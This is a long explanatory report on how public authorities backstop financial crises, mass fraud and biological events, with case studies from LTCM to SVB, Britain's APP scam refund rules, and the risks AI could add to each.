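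Firms can also fail together because they hold the same asset or depend on the same company, like the 300 insured businesses that all used one developer's model.

### Why a central bank can stop a run

A central bank could lend 82 to the bank in the example, with the bank's loans as security. The bank would then have enough cash to pay every depositor. It would collect on its loans over the following years, repay the central bank with interest and still have most of its 8 left. It would avoid the loss of 10, which came only from selling loans in a hurry. In practice, most depositors stop asking for their money once they know they can have it.

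A rich private lender could make the same loan once, but its funds are limited. If the lender is a bank, most of those funds come from its own depositors, who may start to fear that their bank will fail too. Depositors at the bank being rescued also have a reason to withdraw early if they think the rescue money might run out. A central bank cannot run out of its own currency, because it lends by creating new money in a bank's account.

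A central bank can run out of foreign currency. When Iceland's three largest banks collapsed in October 2008, most of their debts were in foreign currency, which Iceland's central bank could not create. A central bank also can't make bad loans good. If a bank's loans are recorded at 90 but worth 60, lending 82 against them shifts the loss to the public. Officials may have a weekend to work out whether a bank is short of cash or insolvent.

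### Three cases that needed no public money

In 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund, had borrowed more than $25 for every dollar of its own. Russia defaulted on part of its debt in August, and investors rushed into the safest assets. The fund had bet on the opposite, and it lost about $4.6 billion in under four months. Big banks had traded with the fund and held similar positions, so a forced sale would have made them lose money on both their trades with the fund and their own holdings.

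The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the American central bank (the Fed), called the banks together. On September 23, 14 of them agreed to put in about $3.6 billion for 90 percent of the fund. They later got their money back with a small profit. The state mostly just invited the banks and hosted the meeting, though the Fed also cut interest rates three times that autumn. The rescue was possible because the firms with the most to lose were few and rich, and already knew each other.

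The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 happened too fast for people to meet and agree on a response. At 2:32 pm an investment company's program began selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts that track the American stock market. It was set to sell at 9 percent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. Other automated traders passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Within a quarter of an hour the Dow Jones index was down about 9 percent on the day.

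An automatic rule at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Most were back to sensible levels by about 3 pm. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but investors who had sold at bad but less extreme prices had to bear their losses. The futures exchange already had the authority to stop trading because everyone who traded there had accepted its rules.

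Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, is the closest of these cases to an AI agent going wrong. On August 1, 2012, it updated its trading software but missed one of eight servers, where an old, disused function started running again. The system made some four million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Within days, investors put in $400 million in exchange for most of the company. Knight's existing shareholders bore the loss, and a rival merged with it the next year. Customers sent their orders elsewhere in the meantime. The loss stopped growing once Knight shut the program off, so the investors knew how large it was when they rescued the firm.

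### Two that did

In 2008, nobody knew how large the losses were. American banks and investors around the world held securities built from home loans that borrowers could not repay, and could not tell which of their trading partners would fail. In March, the Fed lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy the investment bank Bear Stearns. Officials found no buyer for Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, and it went bankrupt on September 15.

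A money market fund, which investors considered as safe as a bank account, had put a little over 1 percent of its assets into Lehman's debt. The loss on that debt pushed the fund's shares below their usual fixed price of a dollar. Within days, investors withdrew about $300 billion from similar funds, including funds that had lent nothing to Lehman. The Treasury ended the run by guaranteeing the funds. It paid no claims and collected about $1.2 billion in fees.

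The Fed lent the insurer AIG $85 billion the day after Lehman failed, and total support eventually reached $182 billion. Congress then authorised $700 billion for wider rescues. The Treasury put about $245 billion of it into banks and got back about $275 billion, and the government gained about $23 billion on AIG. Those profits are smaller than they look, because no private investor would have taken the same risk on the same terms. Taxpayers also lived through the recession, in which unemployment reached 10 percent.

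Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed much faster. On Wednesday, March 8, 2023, it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and planned to raise capital. On Thursday customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and asked to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday, when regulators closed the bank. More than 90 percent of its deposits were above the $250,000 federal insurance limit. On Sunday regulators closed Signature Bank and promised that depositors at both banks would get all their money back. The Fed also opened a new programme that lent to banks against the full face value of their bonds, so that they would not have to sell them at a loss as SVB had.

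On March 16, eleven of the largest American banks tried to rescue First Republic Bank by depositing $30 billion with it, more than eight times the amount that had saved Long-Term Capital Management. Customers kept leaving, and the bank lost more than $100 billion of other deposits in the quarter. Regulators seized it on May 1 and sold it to JPMorgan. The rescuing banks could not make thousands of uninsured customers keep their money there.

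| Case | Loss | Speed | Who paid | What came back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-Term Capital Management, 1998 | $4.6 billion | Under 4 months | 14 banks, $3.6 billion | All of it, with a small profit |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Nearly $1 trillion of share value, briefly | About half an hour | Investors who sold low | Most of the value, the same afternoon |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | More than $460 million | 45 minutes | Shareholders, then new investors | Nothing, but the business survived in a merger |
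| 2008 rescues | No agreed total | Days, after Lehman | The Treasury and the Fed | More than the sums put into banks and AIG |
| SVB and Signature, 2023 | About $22.5 billion, on first estimates | Two days at SVB | The deposit insurance fund | About $16 billion, through a charge on larger banks |

### The two American triggers

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, normally has to deal with a failed bank in whatever way costs its insurance fund least. Customers with uninsured deposits therefore usually risk losing some money. In 2023, regulators could protect these customers only by using the systemic risk exception to this rule.

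At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Fed's board must recommend the exception in writing. The Treasury Secretary then decides, after consulting the President, and can approve it only on finding that the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability and that the exception would avoid or reduce that harm. The FDIC must recover any loss to its fund through a special charge on the banking industry, and Congress's auditors review the decision. In March 2023 both boards voted unanimously to recommend it.

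The Fed can always lend to ordinary banks against good security. To lend more widely, it needs section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which dates from 1932 and applies only in "unusual and exigent circumstances". At least five governors must normally vote to use it. Congress tightened the rules in 2010 because the Fed had used this power for Bear Stearns and AIG. The Treasury Secretary must now approve each programme, and borrowers must be solvent and unable to get adequate credit elsewhere. The programme must also be open to a broad group, which the Fed defines as at least five eligible borrowers, and can't be set up to save a single company from bankruptcy.

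Both tests rest on judgement. A governor can compare storm damage with FEMA's per-person figure, but no dollar threshold defines a systemic bank failure or exigent circumstances. The usual defence is that if a threshold were published, creditors of any firm above it would assume they were probably safe and stop monitoring the firm. Lawmakers can also choose the wrong number. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which banks automatically face stricter supervision from $50 billion of assets to $250 billion, and SVB, with about $209 billion, fell below the new threshold.

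However, rescues depend on officials' judgement, which makes them hard to predict. Lehman failed without a rescue in September 2008, and the Fed rescued AIG the next day. Fed officials later said that Lehman did not have enough good collateral for a loan, but the economist Laurence Ball reviewed the evidence and concluded that it did.

### How AI could start a panic, or speed one up

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together the financial authorities of the major economies, has identified several ways that AI could weaken the financial system. Finadium's *FSB calls for review of existing regs as AI adoption accelerates* lists dependence on outside providers, market correlations, cyber risk and model risk. Market correlations could multiply the forced sales in the fund example. If ten funds take advice from similar models, they may buy the same assets, and one 5 percent fall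 would then force ten sales of 45 instead of one.

According to Finance Magnates' *ECB Sounds the Alarm on AI in Finance*, the European Central Bank (ECB) has made the same point about asset managers that rely on a few AI providers, warning of "costly adjustments in markets". This risk is still inferred mostly from how markets work, and no crash so far is clearly traceable to it. But large hedge funds, whose borrowing would amplify a crash, are near their highest leverage since the Fed's records began in 2013, according to the Hong Kong outlet Now Finance. An exchange can pause trading, as the futures exchange did in 2010, but it cannot stop lenders from demanding repayment.

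Several large American banks suffered outages in November 2026, apparently as a side effect of defending against AI. Bank and intelligence sources told Congress that AI models were finding so many security flaws that organisations were rushing out more updates than their systems could take, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, also blamed the patching and assured customers that their money was safe, according to Betz (2026) in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*.

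Central bank lending could not fix a longer outage or an attack that corrupted account records. The bank might have plenty of money but no way of knowing whom to pay. Its customers could not withdraw their money while it was offline, but many might do so when it came back.

Spreading fake news requires no technical access. In 2019 false rumours on WhatsApp led customers to queue at branches of Britain's Metro Bank, and in May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved American share prices. AI makes such fakes cheap to produce and to tailor to a particular bank's customers. Central bank lending works best against runs on sound banks, and customers below the insurance limit have little reason to join one. Timing is the harder problem. When SVB failed, regulators had a weekend to vote on their response. Companies may soon use AI agents to manage their cash, and a few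 thousand agents told to keep it safe could all respond to the same false report within minutes, even at a weekend.

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025) noted that global technology providers were gaining control of more of the AI supply chain. The board has since settled on 12 sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI, though its guidance does not bind anyone until national authorities act on it. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20's finance ministers on August 31, 2026 about growing market leverage and frontier AI models, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). In June, the board's members had said they were particularly worried about several shocks arriving together (FSB, 2026).

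### If a heavily financed AI company failed

Market specialists worry more about AI than they did a year ago. The Federal Reserve's *November 2025 Financial Stability Report Overview* (2025) mentions AI as a possible cause of a sharp fall in asset prices. Now Finance reports that by autumn 2026, 87 percent of the people the Fed surveyed named AI as a prominent risk, up from 50 percent in the survey published in May. Their concerns included cyberattacks, complicated financing and disappointing profits.

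An AI developer's failure could spread in several steps. Suppose the developer can no longer pay for the computing power it has ordered. The company that built the data centre probably borrowed against those payments from banks, bond investors or private credit funds (which lend outside the banking system), and it now defaults. A chipmaker that guaranteed the payments has to make them just as it loses a customer, and any stake it holds in the developer loses value. Investors sell shares in similar companies, and funds that borrowed to buy those shares have to sell other assets.

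Seven technology companies have more than $3 trillion of leases, purchase contracts and guarantees that their balance sheets do not show as debt, according to the Fed. The ECB counted more than $4 trillion, using a different method and a list of eight companies that includes Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, compares these obligations with the $49 billion of assets that Citigroup had to take back in December 2007 from vehicles it had kept off its books.

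Those totals are a poor guide to likely losses. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the Fed's figure from company filings and found that most of it was the seven companies' own leases and orders. Guarantees for other companies made up about 4 percent. The largest is Nvidia's promise of up to $105 billion if certain tenants of an Ohio data centre campus go bankrupt or stop paying. A rich company can honour its own leases. But lenders could lose more than the 4 percent, because repayment of the loans behind the data centres depends on those leases being paid.

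Much depends on who made the loans. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data centre developers, private credit and the utilities involved, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That total includes plenty of lending to healthy companies. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) judges that euro area banks have ample capital and could be hurt mainly through their links with other financial firms. Wu's *How AI boom exposes investors to risk* (2026) reports that the Bank for International Settlements is concerned about how much of the money flows through loosely regulated private credit. Private credit funds often limit how quickly investors can withdraw, which prevents a run on the fund but pushes investors who need cash to sell other assets.

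Fed officials think the technology giants might absorb the losses of the smaller firms they support, or might turn out to be far more exposed than their accounts show. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said in November that complex financing could make it harder to see who bears the losses, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). Similar uncertainty made lenders stop trusting each other in 2008.

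### Is an AI developer like a bank?

The best argument for treating a large developer like a bank is that other organisations depend on its services. Most deployments rely on one of three providers, and if one of them stopped overnight, hospitals and banks that had built its models into their work might have no quick replacement. A developer can also suffer something like a bank run, in which suppliers who hear rumours ask for payment in advance, lenders refuse to renew loans, and a company with good long-term prospects runs out of cash. Governments have rescued companies other than banks before. The US Treasury put about $80 billion into the car industry during the financial crisis and got back about $70 billion.

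Unlike a bank, an AI developer has no depositors who can all demand their money at once. Its largest obligations are payments for computing power over many years, and it could renegotiate those in bankruptcy while continuing to operate, as several American airlines have done. A rival could also buy its chips and models. A developer with cash reserves as large as Anthropic's would take a while to run out of money. If a developer failed because customers would not pay enough to cover its costs, an emergency loan would only postpone the failure.

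In exchange for their protection, banks also pay insurance premiums, meet capital requirements and undergo regular inspections before any crisis. AI developers have accepted no comparable obligations, so a promise to rescue them would encourage risk-taking without the rules that limit it at banks.

The law makes a bank-style rescue of an AI developer difficult. The systemic risk exception applies only to insured banks, and the Fed can't set up a programme to save a single company. It could lend to a broad group of solvent firms that the developer's failure had cut off from credit, such as data centre owners. To rescue the developer, officials would probably have to ask Congress for money, a process that in 2008 took two weeks and included a failed first vote.

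Officials could instead protect the service and let the owners lose their investment, much as they protected SVB's depositors but not its shareholders. Britain did this when the energy supplier Bulb failed in 2021, lending money to keep it running until a competitor took over its customers. For an AI developer, someone would have to pay the computing bills from the first day, and staff who knew how to run its models would have to stay.

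## Mass fraud and losses spread over many victims

A bank run gives officials a deadline, usually Monday morning, but fraud almost never does, even when it costs more. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the documentary series Frontline, describes a man named Simon who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings to a scammer. He was too ashamed to tell most of his family, so his loss seems unlikely to have caused public alarm.

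Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses to internet crime in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about $63 per resident, more than thirty times the $2.01 per resident that FEMA uses to judge a state's public costs after a disaster. The monthly loss was over $5 per resident, compared with $4.08 for the winter storm that led to a disaster declaration for Delaware. But these losses are private and don't come from a single event, so any rule that looks for one would miss them.

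Even the direction of the trend depends on how frauds are dated. British bank customers lost 19 percent more to authorised push payment (APP) scams, which trick people into sending money, in 2025 than in 2024, according to figures that count a scam when the bank closes the claim. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the British payments regulator commissioned, counts these scams on the day the money left and found that losses were about 21 percent lower after October 2024 than in 2023. Both figures can be right, because victims of investment scams may take a year or more to realise that the investment never existed.

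### Reported losses and estimated losses

The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025, up from 859,532 the year before. About 453,000 of them concerned fraud, with losses of more than $17.7 billion, an average of roughly $39,000 each. Investment scams caused the largest losses, at $8.6 billion, followed by schemes that trick companies into redirecting payments, at $3 billion, and fake technical support, at $2.1 billion. People over 60 lost about $7.7 billion, 37 percent more than in 2024.

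Many fraud victims never report the crime. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) gives an estimate about seven times the FBI's total, and Fortune mentions estimates of more than $500 billion a year. Any such figure depends heavily on a guess about how many victims don't report.

British losses are smaller but also rising. Payment fraud of all kinds cost £659.5 million in the first half of 2026, 8 percent more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Unauthorised payment fraud fell slightly, while losses from scams in which customers made the payment themselves rose 22 percent.

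### How much of it involves AI

The FBI's 2025 figures were the first to count AI separately. More than 22,000 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is about 4 percent of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million. AARP, the American association for older people, lists cloned voices in "family in distress" calls and deepfakes in investment schemes among the methods scammers use.

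The FBI warns that this may be an undercount. The count mostly depends on victims noticing AI, and they are least likely to notice the best fakes. But some victims may blame AI for an ordinary con. The average loss in an AI complaint was about $40,000, almost the same as for fraud in general, so there is no sign yet that AI makes each theft larger.

Projections are much higher than these measurements. In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte forecast that generative AI could push American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027. That figure covers all fraud, since Deloitte's starting point of $12.3 billion in 2023 is close to the FBI's count of losses from all internet crime that year. Reported losses have since grown by almost 30 percent a year, nearly as fast as Deloitte expected, but the FBI has tied only a small part of those losses to AI.

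Criminals can clone a voice from a short recording, such as a video on social media. Deepfake video can also fool people who try to verify a request face to face. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues.

Automated conversation may matter more in the long run, because it can make smaller frauds profitable. Suppose a fraudster has to chat with 500 people to find one who pays, and each conversation costs £20 in wages. The fraudster has to take more than £10,000 from each victim to make a profit. If software can hold the same conversation for 20p, anything above £100 is profitable. AI could therefore lead to far more victims with much smaller losses, which people are less likely to report. Frontier Economics found more low-value scams in Britain in the spring and summer of 2025, though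 it does not link them to AI.

### Two frauds that private recovery could not handle

Albania had few working banks after communism, and in the mid-1990s companies began offering savers interest that eventually reached 30 percent a month or more. The companies paid old depositors with new depositors' money. About two-thirds of the population had invested by late 1996, and the companies owed roughly $1.2 billion, nearly half the country's annual output. The first large scheme stopped paying in November, and others collapsed in January 1997.

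Protests in the south became an armed revolt. Soldiers and police deserted, looters emptied army weapon stores, and about 2,000 people died. The government fell, and in April an Italian-led force of about 7,000 troops arrived with UN Security Council backing. Albania needed the state to restore order, but its next government refused to compensate depositors from the budget.

The losses from the Albanian fraud hit at an identifiable time because most of the country had put its savings into the same few companies. American fraud is spread over many separate schemes, and reported losses are less than 0.1 percent of annual output. Even losses of $500 billion would be under 2 percent. For the United States to have a similar outcome, one scheme, or several that depended on each other, would have to reach a large share of households before failing.

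Fraud against American pandemic unemployment benefits is the closer precedent for AI-enabled fraud. In March 2020 Congress extended unemployment pay to self-employed workers and at first let them certify their own eligibility, because checking would have delayed money that millions needed. Criminals, some abroad, filed claims with stolen identities. GAO later estimated that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. States had recovered only about $1.2 billion by 2023.

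Each false claim was worth a few hundred dollars a week, but together they cost as much as the largest loss that one very rich AI developer might be able to pay. The state was the victim, the only possible payer, and the only party that could tighten the checks. Many states hired companies to verify claimants' faces and documents, but people can now use AI to make convincing fakes of both cheaply.

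### A £10,000 loss under the British rules

Governments have mostly responded to ordinary fraud with policing and rules on who repays the victim. If a thief gets into an account and moves the money, British and American banks generally have to refund it. The harder case is an authorised push payment scam, in which the customer makes the transfer because the fraudster has lied about who will receive it or what it is for. Seers, reporting for Reuters, calls Britain the only country that makes banks refund these payments. The scams cost £576.4 million in 2025, and banks returned £354.3 million of that.

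The British rules took effect on October 7, 2024, and Pay.UK's *FPS Reimbursement Rules* (2026) set out the procedure for transfers over the country's main instant payment system. Suppose a fraudster posing as a builder persuades someone to send £10,000 to an account at another British bank. Once the victim reports the fraud, their bank has two business hours to alert the receiving bank, which can send any evidence within three business days.

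The victim's bank then decides alone whether the claim qualifies. It normally has to pay within five business days of the report, though it can pause that deadline while it waits for information, and it must decide within 35 business days. If it deducts the maximum excess of £100, the victim gets £9,900. It then bills the receiving bank for half, £4,950, which is due within another five business days. The receiving bank pays because it provided the account that the fraudster used. If the banks later recover the full £10,000, each takes back its £4,950 and the victim gets the remaining £100.

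| Case | Victim bears | Victim's bank bears | Receiving bank bears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £10,000 loss, full excess | £100 | £4,950 | £4,950 |
| £10,000 loss, bank waives the excess | Nothing | £5,050 | £4,950 |
| £10,000 loss, vulnerable victim | Nothing | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| £10,000 loss, bank proves gross negligence | £10,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| £100,000 loss, full excess | £15,100 | £42,450 | £42,450 |

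The last row reflects a cap of £85,000 per claim. The Payment Systems Regulator had planned a cap of £415,000 but lowered it after payment firms warned that large refunds could threaten their solvency and put off investors. Its *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024) acknowledges these concerns. A small payment firm can be judgment-proof too. The lower cap still covers more than 95 percent of reimbursable losses by value, but someone who lost as much as Simon would get back only about a seventh of the money.

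The rules also exclude payments abroad and disputes with genuine traders, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025). They do not cover someone who moves money to their own account at a crypto exchange and pays the fraudster from there. Victims must claim within 13 months of the last payment. A claims company that represented 594 victims of investment scams told Frontier Economics that such victims may take up to 18 months on average to report. The company profits from claims, but if its figure is roughly right, the deadline excludes many of the people with the largest losses.

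### What the refunds changed

Banks returned 88 percent of the money lost in eligible claims over the first 18 months and closed 82 percent of claims within five business days, according to Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Frontier Economics puts the refunded share at 65 percent when scams that the rules leave out are included, up from 54 percent before. The share ranges from 21 percent at one firm to 94 percent at another, partly because firms record claims differently.

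The best evidence that the rules also prevented fraud comes from the receiving banks, few of which had paid anything towards refunds before October 2024. The five firms that had received the most fraud, relative to the payments they handled, cut that rate by between 52 and 94 percent. The five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23 percent. Frontier Economics could not measure what would have happened in Britain without the rules, and the firms with the worst records had the most room to improve anyway. But firms told its interviewers that the cost of refunds had pushed them to act.

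Some of the fraud may have moved to foreign accounts and crypto exchanges. Scam payments from Britain to foreign accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Those to crypto exchanges rose from around £59 million to £153 million, though they had been growing since before the regulator settled the rules. The fall in domestic scams was worth £73 million a year, while extra controls and administration cost payment firms £44 million to £56 million. If the rules caused the whole rise in foreign payments, and also prevented some scams that victims have yet to report, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. Frontier Economics thinks the true figure is probably positive, because fraud would otherwise have grown.

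In its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), UK Finance, the banks' trade body, accepts that refunds have helped victims but wants the largest online platforms to face tougher duties, since most scams start online or by phone. The regulator is due to consult in December 2026 on changes, including yearly data collection on the platforms fraudsters use most, and to decide in May 2027.

### Whether refunds make victims careless

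A customer who expects a refund has less reason to check who is asking for money. The regulator introduced the £100 excess to reduce this moral hazard, and it lets banks refuse to refund customers who were grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a specific warning that a payment was probably a scam.

Banks have refused only 3 percent of claims for lack of care, and the share fell to 2 percent in early 2026. Frontier Economics found no evidence that people had become less careful, and little sign of customers inventing scams to claim refunds. But refusals are a weak measure of carelessness, because the bank has to prove gross negligence, and firms told the evaluators that this was hard even when they thought a customer had been careless.

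In January 2025, only 24 percent of consumers knew that the refund rules existed. People can't become less careful because of a protection they haven't heard of, so moral hazard may grow as more people learn about the rules. A fraudster could also mention the refund to reassure a hesitant victim.

Some older evidence suggests that refunds don't make customers very careless. Before 2024, many large banks followed a voluntary refund code. In 2023 its members returned 68 percent of their customers' losses, while other firms returned 17 percent. Yet average losses on payments covered by the code were just over a quarter of those on other payments. The code's members may have had better systems, but a large rise in carelessness should still have raised their losses.

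### Singapore and Australia

Singapore leaves more of the loss with customers. Its Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, covers phishing, in which a fake website or message impersonates a real organisation to capture the victim's login details. Banks must delay risky actions for 12 hours after someone activates a new security token, send real-time alerts and let customers freeze their accounts at any hour. Telephone companies must block text messages from unauthorised senders and filter out known malicious links.

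If the bank has failed in any of its duties, it bears the whole loss. If only the telephone company has failed, it pays. If neither has failed, the customer bears the loss. The framework excludes payments that the victim knowingly made, so the person who sent £10,000 to a fake builder would get nothing. Since July 2025, however, Singapore's police have been able to order banks to restrict the account of someone who ignores warnings and who they believe is about to pay a scammer. Without such an order, a bank might hesitate to spend weeks blocking a customer's own instructions.

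Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in February 2025, is broader. The government can designate whole sectors, starting with banks, telephone companies and certain online platforms, and firms in them must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams. Fines can exceed A$50 million. Victims get no automatic refund, but they can complain to the companies involved and then go to an outside dispute body, which may divide the loss among the firms that broke their duties. The victim of the £10,000 scam might recover part of the loss from a social network, which the British rules do not allow, but only after a finding that a company had broken its duties.

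### Thieves in another country

Lack of money is not the main problem in any of these countries. American banks earned about $268 billion in 2024, more than twelve times the losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. The banks could pay refunds on the British model, though probably at some cost to their other customers. But American law leaves most of the loss from authorised payments with the victim.

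Private parties trying to recover losses have no authority over the thieves, who are often abroad. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the head of a Cambodian business group, over compounds where trafficked workers ran online scams. They also moved to confiscate about $15 billion of bitcoin, nearly three-quarters of a year's reported American losses. No bank or insurer could have seized it, but even the American government could not take Chen himself into custody. Cambodia arrested him in January 2026 and sent him to China.

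### Where AI developers would fit

None of the three schemes covers AI developers. The British rules bind payment firms, Singapore's add telephone companies and Australia's add online platforms. The British results suggest that liability prevents the most fraud when it falls on a company that can see the crime and stop it. A receiving bank can notice a new account that collects large transfers from strangers, but a language model's developer may see only a friendly message with no sign that a payment will follow.

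It is also hard to prove which model was used, because a bank transfer identifies both banks but not the model that wrote the messages or cloned the voice. The FBI's figure relies largely on what victims noticed, which is far too little evidence to make a developer pay half of a particular loss.

Voice-cloning services are better placed than general developers because they could require proof of the speaker's consent. Consumer Reports, an American testing organisation, examined six such products in 2025 and found that four had no meaningful technical check for consent. An Australian minister could bring these services into that country's scheme by designating them as a new sector, without a new act of Parliament. The scheme would still not cover gangs that run freely downloadable models on their own computers.

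## Biological events and harms that money cannot repair

Payment cannot reverse a death the way a bank refund can undo a fraud. Epidemics also tend to exceed the authority, means and money of private parties at about the same time.

Suppose each infected person passes a disease to two others within five days. One case leads to 64 new cases after one month and 4,096 after two. If 60 percent of infected people isolate before they infect anyone, each case leads to 0.8 others on average and the outbreak dies out. If only 40 percent do, each case leads to 1.2 others and the outbreak keeps growing. If each infected person would otherwise infect five others, more than 80 percent must isolate for the outbreak to die out.

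Only a government can order an infected person to stay at home. Many people isolate without an order. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that Americans' visits to businesses fell by 60 percent in spring 2020, and that legal restrictions explained only seven percentage points of the fall. But an infected person who feels well and needs the wages is harder to persuade than a frightened customer. American states hold most of the power to order isolation. Federal officials can detain travellers only for diseases that the President has listed, so a new pathogen might first need an executive order.

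Private companies can make vaccines, but they have little reason to stock one for a disease that nobody currently has. The government is often the only buyer. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of the COVID-19 vaccine they were developing, if regulators authorised it.

A pandemic also causes correlated losses, because it closes restaurants in every city at once. American insurers began adding virus exclusions to standard business policies in 2006, after the SARS outbreak. In 2020 their trade association estimated that closures were costing small firms $255 billion to $431 billion a month. Covering those losses would have used up the industry's capital of about $800 billion in two or three months. The association had a reason to estimate high, because it was fighting proposals to make insurers pay despite the exclusions, but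 paying even a quarter of the estimated losses would have bankrupted many insurers within a year.

### The anthrax letters and COVID-19

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so officials had no need to close schools or restrict travel. But spores leaked from the envelopes in sorting machines and contaminated buildings the letters had only passed through.

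The Washington mail centre where two of the dead had worked stayed closed for over two years, and cleaning it cost about $130 million. A later study estimated the cost of the whole clean-up at about $320 million, or $64 million for each death. The FBI puts the total damage above $1 billion. Private recovery worked at one site, but slowly. The publisher whose Florida offices received a letter sold the contaminated building for $40,000 in 2003, and it reopened in 2007 after contractors cleaned it for the new owner.

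The president made no Stafford Act declaration for the attacks. According to the Congressional Research Service, police on Capitol Hill at first worked without a clear command structure, then hired an outside consultant to run the response. Most of those involved did not know that the existing federal plan could have helped them. FEMA had the experience to coordinate the agencies but had only an advisory role.

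The investigation took more than eight years. The FBI concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. Scientific reviewers later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. The federal government was the only defendant to pay a victim's family, paying $2.5 million to settle with the widow of the first person who died.

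COVID-19 killed about 1.2 million Americans. By April 2020 every state was under a major disaster declaration at the same time, which had never happened before. The declarations let FEMA pay for emergency medical care and up to $9,000 toward each funeral.

| | Anthrax letters, 2001 | COVID-19 in the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | 5 | About 1.2 million |
| Public cost | Hundreds of millions of dollars | About $4.6 trillion in federal relief |
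| Insured loss | No agreed figure | About $44 billion worldwide, on one broker's estimate |
| Stafford Act declaration | None | Major disaster in all 50 states |
| Who was liable | A government scientist, according to the FBI | Nobody, in practice |

Insurers worldwide paid out about 1 percent as much for COVID-19 as the American government alone spent on it. Most American judges ruled that a closure order was not the "direct physical loss or damage" that business policies cover. Britain's Supreme Court read many British policies more broadly in 2021, which helped firms there, but a policy's wording matters much less than the size of the loss.

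The anthrax attacks show that a biological event can need a state response even when it kills very few people. An AI-assisted attack that failed to cause an epidemic could still contaminate buildings, frighten the public and take years to investigate.

### Emergency declarations

American officials used several powers to respond to COVID-19. The health secretary declared a public health emergency on January 31, 2020, which relaxed some federal rules for 90 days at a time. Stafford Act declarations released disaster money, and another declaration protected makers of medical products from lawsuits. None of these declarations required a set number of cases or deaths.

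The World Health Organization (WHO) also relies on judgement. Its director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern after hearing from an expert committee. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated response. The committee split over COVID-19 at its first meeting, and the director-general declared an emergency a week later, with fewer than 100 known cases outside China. Since September 2025 the rules have included a higher level, a "pandemic emergency", for diseases that are spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting economies.

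Neither level releases much money or lets the WHO order a lockdown, and the WHO's advice to governments is not binding. The United States rejected the rules that created the higher level, and it left the WHO in January 2026.

Numerical triggers can act too late in an epidemic. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds that would pay poor countries if an outbreak met set conditions, including a minimum number of deaths and a waiting period. COVID-19 met them at the end of March 2020, two months after the WHO's emergency declaration. The scheme then paid about $196 million to 64 countries. At the rate of spread in the example above, one case could become thousands in two months.

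### When nobody can sue the vaccine maker

American law partly replaces private liability in a health emergency. Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005, the health secretary can issue a declaration covering vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures against a named threat. People injured by these products can't sue the companies that made or distributed them, or the staff who gave them, except for wilful misconduct. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) explains that Congress feared companies would otherwise refuse to make products for an emergency. Ten declarations were in effect in May 2026, for threats including anthrax, Ebola and pandemic influenza. The one for COVID-19 runs to the end of 2029.

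In exchange, injured people can claim from the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. It pays medical expenses, lost earnings and a death benefit, and courts can't review its decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries*. Claimants normally have one year to file, and they pay for their own lawyers.

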